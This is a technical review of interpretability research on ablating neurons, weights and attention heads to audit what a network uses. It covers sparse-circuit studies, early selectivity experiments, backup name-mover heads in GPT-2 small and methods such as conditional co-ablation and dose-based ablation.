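A Python string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit that picks the right mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
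2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Only one neuron in this circuit distinguishes the two marks. Replacing its activation with the mean would erase the difference, which nothing else in the circuit could supply, so a single-unit audit should detect this neuron. However, the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels are not used only for this task. They have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them.

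### Circuit size and cost

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model (one without the limit on nonzero weights) that predicted its training data equally well. This does not show that the sparse model uses fewer units per concept, because a dense model has more edges per node, so its circuits would contain more edges even with the same number of nodes.

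*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeats the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories, and reports node counts. On two tasks about matching pronouns to names, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense one. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models needed fewer nodes, and by a smaller factor.

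Gao and colleagues found that zeroing more weights in a model of fixed width shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The method is also hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

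### Concepts that still occupy several nodes

Even with almost all weights set to zero, some concepts are spread across more than one node. In the circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested, an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a later attention channel adds them up.

The nesting depth also has two sources, attention layers 2 and 3, which both write it to the same residual channel. Their contributions rise and fall together, so Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit by removing the layer 3 contribution and scaling up the one from layer 2. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked it on ordinary code. Zeroing the layer 3 contribution raised the model's loss by 0.004, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the layer 2 contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. The model therefore uses both contributions, but scaling up the one from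 layer 2 mostly compensates for removing the one from layer 3.

They write that concepts in the harder tasks are often "still smeared across a number of nodes which also perform other tasks", though much less than in dense models. They suggest this may be because a little superposition is useful to a model whatever limits are placed on it, or because their models are too narrow to give every concept its own node.

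### When a small circuit hides a spread-out concept

Drori's main finding is that pruning can produce a small, readable circuit that does not match what the intact model does. One reason is that transformers normalize the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size. Suppose 16 nodes each add 0.0625 to the signal for the right answer. If pruning keeps only four of them, the signal falls from 1 to 0.25. But if the rest of the stream shrinks too, normalization can scale the signal back up, so four nodes appear to produce a signal that takes 16 in the intact model. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the intact model, the circuits became much larger.

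Other checks also raised doubts about the pruned circuits. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which a female name had to be followed by "when" and a male name by "is", compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. In another task, the pronoun had to match the first of two names, and Drori pruned only on sentences whose two names differed in gender. When both names had the same gender, the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost zero probability because they had learned to pick the opposite of the second name's gender.

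Drori also ablated nodes one at a time and found that most of the 20 with the largest effects were missing from the pruned circuits. Many of these missing nodes had activations with no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects that they only keep the network in its normal range, much like the steady signal in Yavuz's capital-city experiment. If so, a single-unit audit of a sparse model can flag many units that have little to do with the concept.

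These results are stronger evidence against pruning than against sparse training, and they do not show that every circuit is wrong. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit passed a demanding test on the unpruned model. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause errors. The unpruned model did start to close long nested lists incorrectly, and so did dense models of similar ability.

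### Limiting activations instead

A limit on weights restricts which connections exist. Gao and colleagues also mildly limit how many units can be active at once, allowing one in four values to be nonzero at several points in the network. They found that some limit on activations helps, but a stricter one worsens the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) rely on activations alone. Each layer of their small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 MLP neurons, of which only eight can be active at a time. To test whether the neurons had recognizable meanings, they had a language model describe each neuron and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% by chance.

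They also measured how concepts spread across neurons, which Gao and colleagues did not. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, then recorded which dense neurons were active whenever a given sparse neuron was. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity that accompanied a typical sparse neuron, while it took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of a dense neuron's activity. A concept with its own neuron in the sparse layer therefore corresponds to a group of neurons in the dense layer, each of which is also active for many other concepts. This method measures which neurons are active together, not the effect of removing one. The dense layer also had one-eighth as many neurons, so the result reflects its smaller size as well as its lack of a sparsity limit.

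### Ablating one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed individual weights instead of whole units in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one nonzero MLP weight to zero, found where in a large body of text the predictions changed most, and showed those passages to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a short Python function such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

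To score a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover little, for example 10%. The score is the smaller of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, which is 90% here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all positions.

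The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed when tested on text not used to write the rules. The stricter test required a reliably high average over ten separate samples of text. Pythia-70m is a small dense language model trained on general text.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
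| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Effect size explains only part of the gap. The dense models had hardly any weights whose removal raised the loss by 0.0001 or more, and smaller effects are harder to tell from noise. But the sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size.

Most nonzero weights failed the stricter test even in the best model. Some of them may have a role that the rules could not express. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, but 0.83 when they could also refer to the previous eight tokens. A rule that passes the test describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes.

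The method can also reveal structure inside a neuron. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, with separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Ablating the whole neuron would remove all of these weights at once. But limiting the number of weights does not guarantee that each one has a measurable effect. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for speech verbs has 86 nonzero input weights, and the effects of 66 were too small to measure.

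### What carries over to ordinary models

Sparse training makes removing one unit at a time more informative, but removing weights from a finished model does not. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) deleted 70% or 90% of the weights of trained image classifiers and then retrained them to recover accuracy. The circuits for individual image classes contained far fewer weights but slightly more nodes (15.6% to 15.9% of all nodes, compared with 15.0% in the original).

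The thinned models were also much more fragile. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of nodes with their mean values, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse models about half, and the 90%-sparse models 1% to 2%. An audit of such a model could flag more units simply because the network has less redundancy. Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity limit can organize a computation around that limit, whereas deleting weights later only thins out a computation that dense training has already organized. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same image classifier both ways.

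Another approach is to look for new units in an ordinary model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. The values computed between the two matrices become units that an experimenter can ablate. Circuits made of these units have fewer connections than circuits from competing methods at the same accuracy. The method doesn't make the original neurons easier to audit, although a later section describes small circuits among the neurons of ordinary models.

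Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one, with linear maps that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed one channel of the sparse model, which registers the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar intervention on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Because the maps are linear, changing one channel of the sparse model moves the dense model's activations along a direction, which can involve many of its units.

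## The first ablation studies of image and text networks, 2017 to 2020

Researchers met most of these problems between 2017 and 2020, when they began removing units from image classifiers and text networks to learn what each unit did. The networks were small by current standards, and transformers have since replaced the kind used for text. But the disagreements among these studies still explain how two careful teams can remove the same kind of unit and draw opposite conclusions.

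### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than other units. They studied three networks. The smallest had two hidden layers and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The other two were convolutional networks, in which each unit applies one small filter at every position in the image. One had 11 layers and sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes, and the other had 50 layers and sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000.

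To measure a unit's preference for a class, they took its average activation on the class that activates it most, μ₁, and its average across all the other classes, μ₂:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit that averages 3 for its preferred class and 1 across the other classes scores 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. The index measures preference for a single class, not how much information a unit carries about the classes. For example, a unit that outputs 1 for five of ten classes and 0 for the rest separates the classes into two equal groups, but scores only 0.38.

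Morcos and colleagues then held each unit's activation at zero and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise in loss was only 0.095, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others. The team concluded that explanations based on highly selective units may be misleading, but cautioned that they had tested selectivity for whole classes, not simpler features.

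Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, in random order. Networks that had memorized randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Memorizing networks trained with dropout withstood removals up to about the fraction of units that dropout had switched off in training, then deteriorated quickly. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that copying information to other units protects a network against dropout, but that training rewards only as many copies as the dropout rate requires. Dropout could produce the same kind of spare capacity in the small example network.

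### The worst-hit class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong score. In one of their networks, which sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, one unit responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Because the 365 classes were equally common, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

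Zhou and colleagues scored each unit by how much removing it lowered accuracy on the class it affected most. In the network's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10 points in some class. More selective units mattered more by this measure, but they also confirmed the earlier finding that such units did not matter more for overall accuracy.

The largest of 365 changes will usually be above zero by chance, so this score needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues removed random directions from the same layer for comparison, and this damaged the worst-hit class less than removing units did. However, the score was only weakly related to a unit's selectivity, with a correlation of about 0.22 in size according to Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but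 many were unimportant.

An audit that lists only units whose removal lowers overall accuracy by more than 1 point would miss the bed unit, but the same ablation scored on bedrooms alone would find it. An empty list in this case comes from the choice of score, not from how the network stores the concept.

Even so, no class depended on a single unit. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) makes the same comparison with random units in an audio model, where switching off 26 neurons associated with classical music and jazz affected genre classification and switching off 26 random neurons did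 not.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of the scene network with dropout on half the units of its last convolutional layer. The worst-class drop shrank for every unit in that layer, which they took to mean that dropout had spread class information across the units. This agrees with the algebra of the small network, where dropout favoured equal shares. The worst-class drops grew in the layer before, so dropout in one layer seems to have made the units of another more important.

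### Removing neurons in ranked order

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argued that removing a single neuron reveals little because most networks have more neurons than they need. They ranked neurons and removed them cumulatively. One ranking used mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's output reduces uncertainty about an image's class.

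When all the neurons of a digit network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones first did more damage than removing neurons at random. This seemed to support Morcos and colleagues. But when each layer was ranked separately, removing the most informative neurons did the most damage. First-layer neurons detect general features that individually reveal little about the class but that every later layer depends on. Second-layer neurons are individually informative but largely redundant.

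A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose two first-layer neurons have information scores of 1 and 2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 10 and 12 points, respectively. Two second-layer neurons have scores of 8 and 9, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, removing the more informative neuron lowers accuracy more, but across all four neurons, higher scores tend to go with smaller drops. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

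The paradox cannot be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues had also looked at each layer of their convolutional networks separately and found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones. The rest may be due to batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training. Those networks used it, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between information and damage in networks trained that way.

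Cumulative removal also revealed spare capacity. One of the CIFAR-10 networks had 500 neurons in its fourth hidden layer. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of them, starting with the most informative, before the network could no longer classify images, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. They found no such surplus in the third hidden layer, where removing about 70 active neurons disabled the network and removing all the others had a negligible effect.

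Ranking neurons by how much information each one carries about the class can also fail. Amjad and colleagues describe two on-off neurons where the class is "yes" if exactly one is on. If the four combinations are equally common, neither neuron alone carries any information about the class, so the ranking puts both at the bottom. Single-unit ablation does better here, because fixing one neuron at zero leaves the network right only half the time.

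### Pairs that do more damage than their members

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a digit-classification network small enough for them to test every pair of units in a layer. The network had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and classified 94.6% of test images correctly.

Removing single units from the first layer had very uneven effects. Without unit 12, accuracy fell by 44.5 points, and the network misclassified most images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Without unit 19, it fell by 11.6 points, with by far the largest loss on the digit 1. Removing any one of four other units hardly changed accuracy, and the input weights of those four had barely changed during training. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

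They then removed units in pairs and compared the damage with the sum of the effects of removing each unit alone. With units 12 and 19 both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s that it had classified correctly when either was removed alone, so testing units one at a time could not have attributed those errors to either unit.

If removing two units together has a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone, this indicates redundancy. Of the OR, ADDER and AND rules for combining two units, only OR produces this excess, because when one unit is removed, the other limits the damage.

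This does not prove that the two units are copies. Suppose a network answers "6" when a score reaches 0.5, and three units contribute 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Removing either of the first two leaves a score of 0.7, and the answer is still right. Removing both leaves 0.4, and the answer is wrong. The units' contributions to the score simply add, but removing both units lowers accuracy by more than the two single removals combined, because the full score was well above the threshold. Meyes and colleagues measured accuracy, so their result could come from duplicate units or from units that each contribute part of a score well above the threshold. Measuring the score itself would distinguish the two cases.

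Testing every pair of units takes little compute in a layer of 20 units, which has 190 pairs, but each of Li and Subramani's five language models has at least 26 billion pairs of neurons. Testing pairs would also not always be enough. Researchers have since found redundancy in a group of six neurons in Llama 3.1, as well as compensation between attention heads.

A year later, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared several signs of a neuron's importance in larger image networks, including the strength of its activation, its selectivity and the damage from removing it. They concluded that none was sufficient alone.

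### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single unit of this period came from a text network. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one character at a time, updating a list of 4,096 numbers as it went. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to decide from these numbers whether a review was positive or negative.

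A threshold on a single unit correctly classified the sentiment of IMDB film reviews 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% when all 4,096 units were used. Radford and colleagues suggested that this unit's value held almost everything the network retained about sentiment. The network wrote favourable reviews when they fixed the unit at a positive value, and mostly unfavourable ones when they fixed it at a negative value.

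The two accuracy figures show that the other units add little to what this unit provides. That would also be true if other units duplicated it, so the figures do not establish that it was the only one carrying the signal. The way Radford and colleagues found the unit does not rule out duplicates either, because they used a classifier with an L1 penalty, which can give all the weight to the strongest of several units that carry the same signal. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) chose the elastic net for their classifiers in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* to avoid this problem.

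Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how well reviews could be classified by sentiment without the sentiment unit. They used the weights that Radford and colleagues had released, and trained classifiers on all units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the percentage of reviews each classifier got right.

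| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon (products) | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (film) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and accuracy on the first set rose slightly. Some other single neurons predicted sentiment about as well as the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random groups of 100 neurons, and most beat the classifier that used the sentiment unit alone. The unit was a good predictor, but many other units also encoded sentiment.

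However, the experiment tested what an observer can decode from the network, not what the network uses. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal, so it could use any information left in the remaining units. They did not remove the unit from the language model while it was predicting text. Retraining can make up for much larger removals. Meyes and colleagues removed about 80% of the filters in one layer of a 19-layer image network, retraining after each round of removals, and ended within 4 points of the original accuracy.

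Radford and colleagues' steering test does bear on whether the network used the unit, since it changed what the network wrote. But the test resembles insertion, which can succeed with one unit even if others carry the same concept. Neither team switched the unit off and measured how well the network then wrote or predicted reviews, so it remained unclear how much the network depended on the unit. Later work studied directions instead of units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the concept of sentiment in a range of large language models.

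Dalvi and colleagues studied recurrent networks for translation and for predicting text. They found that language categories with few members, such as determiners ("the") and coordinating conjunctions ("and", "but"), depended on few neurons, while open-ended categories, such as verbs and locations, were spread across many more.

### Networks trained against selectivity

By 2020 these results looked hard to reconcile. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blamed the method the studies shared, ablation. Ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it, so it cannot show whether a network trained without such a unit would have done just as well. They added that redundancy can make the measured damage misleading.

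Instead, they added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalizes the units' average selectivity, measured with the index from Morcos and colleagues. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. In another network, trained on small photographs from ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network they tested worse.

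Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units. They searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity and found that selectivity had fallen in those too. An image classifier can therefore work well with hardly any units, or combinations of units, that respond to only one class. Selectivity for simpler features, such as curves, might still be necessary.

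The objection defeats the claim that networks in general need a certain kind of unit. It is weaker against audits, because an auditor usually wants to know what one finished network relies on, and the network as trained is the right one to test for that. Redundancy remains a problem in both cases.

In their later paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos propose an experiment to test whether a network relies on single neurons or on combinations of them. An experimenter would first remove single neurons that respond to a feature such as curves, then remove a direction that represents curves across many neurons. If removing the direction harms performance on images of round objects more than removing single neurons does, the network relies more on the distributed encoding than on any one neuron.

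## Attention heads that take over when another head is removed

Redundancy also complicates ablation in transformers, where removing one attention head can change how much other heads contribute. Researchers described this effect in detail while studying how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes one kind of sentence. Others later found similar compensation in a much larger model, and two groups proposed different explanations for it in 2026.

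### Choosing between two names

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 heads. The main steps are:

1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others use this signal to turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Three heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the text, which raises the score for "Mary".

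The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call these negative name movers and speculate that they limit the loss from confident mistakes. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind.

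To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but erases the information about which name occurs twice. When they removed the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little began to copy the right name. They called these heads backup name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) measured how much the backup heads matter. The intact model's margin between the right name and the wrong one averaged 2.57 on their sentences. The table shows how far this margin fell when they set heads to zero.

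| Heads removed | Sum of the effects of removing each alone | Effect of removing all together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing one name mover lowers the margin by 0.10 on average, or about 4%, so an auditor who flags only effects above 10% could easily miss all three. Removing the three together lowers it by only 11%. Removing all eleven heads halves the margin, which is almost twice the sum of the single effects. These figures measure the margin rather than accuracy, so the excess over that sum cannot be explained by a score that started well above the threshold for a right answer, as it could in Meyes and colleagues' digit network.

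Gong and colleagues also measured what each head adds directly to the margin. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Removing the name movers raises the backups' contribution to 1.68 and that of the other heads to 0.39. The heads outside the documented backup group therefore offset slightly more of the loss (1.17) than the backups do (1.11). Those heads include the two negative name movers, so part of the recovery may come from these two lowering the margin less, rather than from extra copying.

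### Compensation in larger models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, as it completed statements about facts such as which sport a person plays. The paper measured two effects for each layer. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its value on another prompt, averaged over 15 prompts.

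For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although it should be at least as large because removal can also deprive later layers of information they need. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the ablation. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly removes units during training, so a network can develop such compensation without it.

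Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair occurs in several model families but is imperfect and noisy. They identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

One cause is the normalization of the residual stream, which also inflated the signal in Drori's pruned circuits. Suppose the stream has two entries, 3 for the right answer and 4 for everything else. Normalization divides each entry by the stream's size, which is 5, so the signal for the answer becomes 3/5, or 0.6. Removing a head that supplies half of the 3 leaves entries of 1.5 and 4 and a size of about 4.27. The rescaled signal is then about 0.35, rather than the 0.30 it would be if still divided by 5.

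The other mechanism is a small set of neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. For example, if a head adds 2 to a score and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.5, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 2.

Neither case involves a dormant component becoming active. Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the prediction from earlier layers. Later layers would then correct some of the error caused by removing a head.

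### Removing the main circuit first

Backups have small effects while the name movers are working, so a search of the intact model tends to rank them low. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, removes the known heads first and looks for heads that become more important as a result. The known heads form the primary set *S*. For each candidate head *u*, the method computes

growth(*u*) = *E*(*u* | *S* removed) − *E*(*u*)

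where *E* is the size of the change in the model's output when *u* is ablated. To calculate it, they take the change in the score of every possible next token and compute the variance of these changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every score therefore counts as no change, because it leaves the probabilities as they were. For small changes, this variance is about twice the KL divergence.

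The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts, 96 in the main experiment, and record its scores.
2. Zero each candidate head in turn and measure the change.
3. Zero the whole primary set and record the new scores.
4. With the primary set still off, zero each candidate again and measure the change from the scores in step 3.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

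In the earlier example with the output max(*A*, *B*), *A* is the primary set. Zeroing *B* changes nothing while *A* is on, but lowers the output from 1 to 0 when *A* is off, so *B* has positive growth. Zeroing a unit *C* that the network never uses changes nothing in either case. Gong and colleagues prove that *B* and *C* can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model. When they do, no score based only on these measurements can distinguish a perfect backup from an irrelevant unit.

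They also prove that the change in a candidate's effect includes all its interactions with the primary set. For two units, the interaction is the joint effect minus both single effects, which is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for *A* and *B*. With three name movers, a candidate has seven possible interactions: one with each name mover, one with each pair and one with all three. Conditional co-ablation measures their total but doesn't separate them. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus one with the model intact. Measuring only the interactions with individual name movers would take 567 runs plus the intact one.

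Gong and colleagues tested the method by checking how highly it ranked the eight documented backups. The score in the table, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, so 0.5 is chance. An attribution score is an estimate, based on gradients, of how much a unit contributes.

| Ranking method | Model tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
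| Best attribution score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Single ablation | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Attribution score, change between states | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

The gain comes mainly from comparing the two states, since an attribution score compared across them does almost as well. The ranking also depends little on the replacement value. With mean, resampled or random values instead of zeros, the AUC was between 0.961 and 0.974.

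Despite an AUC of 0.941, the method placed only four of the eight documented backups among its top eight candidates, and about six in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them put all eight in the top 20, though a ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

The documented list may be incomplete, so Gong and colleagues tested whether the top eight heads compensate when the name movers are removed. They removed the name movers and fixed the outputs of those eight heads at their values in the intact model, so that the heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they fixed the documented backups and 0.27 when they fixed random heads. But fixing the eight heads chosen by the best attribution score, none of them a documented backup, lowered the margin by 1.36. Heads outside the documented group evidently respond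 too, and a large loss in this test does not show that a method has found the backups.

An auditor can also find clues to the backups in the intact model by comparing heads with each other instead of examining each one alone. Without any ablation, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93. Documented backups also attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads, and someone who already knows the task could check this directly.

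Evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested eight of them on repeating a sequence of tokens. They removed four heads known to do this, plus ten more chosen by each method. In every model, removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused more damage than removing ten random heads. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.70 times that of the random choice, but it was 6.86 times for heads chosen by the best attribution score on the intact model. The clear advantage of conditional co-ablation in GPT-2 small therefore did not carry over to this test.

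### Lost content or mere disturbance

Removing several components at once might change how a network behaves regardless of which components they are. Gong and colleagues checked for this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. With these as the primary set, the AUC for the backups averaged only 0.40. The backups therefore become more important when the name movers are missing, not whenever the network is disturbed to a similar degree.

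Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a more direct control in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds a disturbance to the residual stream, equal to the mean minus the actual output. The control instead adds the same numbers in shuffled positions, so (3, −1, 0) might become (0, 3, −1). The shuffled disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed.

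In the smallest MambaVision model, tested on 50,000 photographs, the real and shuffled disturbances lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 percentage points over 12 blocks. Ablating the block with the largest effect lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and its shuffled disturbances lowered it by 1.29. An auditor would flag this block as the most important in the model, although the damage mainly reflects how sensitive the network is at that position.

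The control can detect damage that depends on content. In DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two image transformers without Mamba blocks, some real ablations did more damage than their controls, by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points respectively. MambaVision differs partly because ablating one of its blocks does little damage, 0.34 points on average, compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small and 1.66 in Swin-T. Relative to that average damage, the content-specific part was about as large in the smallest MambaVision model (0.20) as in Swin-T (0.24), and much smaller than in DeiT-Small (0.91).

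Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest model caused a drop of 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffling all six disturbances caused a drop of 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle within each stage of the network to keep aligned disturbances aligned. The blocks therefore jointly carry content that removing them one at a time does not reveal.

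The evidence is much weaker for pairs. Kousar and Zia ran the control on the four pairs whose combined effect most exceeded the sum of their single effects, and only one pair did significantly more damage than its aligned control. A combined effect larger than the sum therefore does not prove that two units back each other up. Gong and colleagues compared their eleven heads with random heads, whose combined effect was roughly the sum of their single effects, but not with shuffled disturbances.

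### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is a fixed response that was already operating before the ablation. They studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true or false, pairing each statement with one that differs only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

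Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on the statement shown and *a*′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2, and their difference is Δ = *a*′ − *a*. If an experimenter replaces the activation with a value *v*, the dose is

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 moves it to the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's value. For example, if the statement's activation is 6 and its partner's is 2, the midpoint is 4 and zero ablation gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2, which goes beyond a full swap. If the activations are 4.5 and 3.5, zero ablation gives a dose of −8. Zero ablation therefore applies doses that the experimenter doesn't choose and that vary between statements. This could help explain why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair to be noisy.

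Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the network respond to the dose. The contribution *E* of a direction *r* is how far the margin for the right verdict falls when *r* takes its value from the partner statement, with the partner's core shifted by the same dose. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they find that

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly that signal affects the verdict through the direction. A direction with positive γ passes the signal on and is called a relay, while one with negative γ works against the signal and is called a counterweight.

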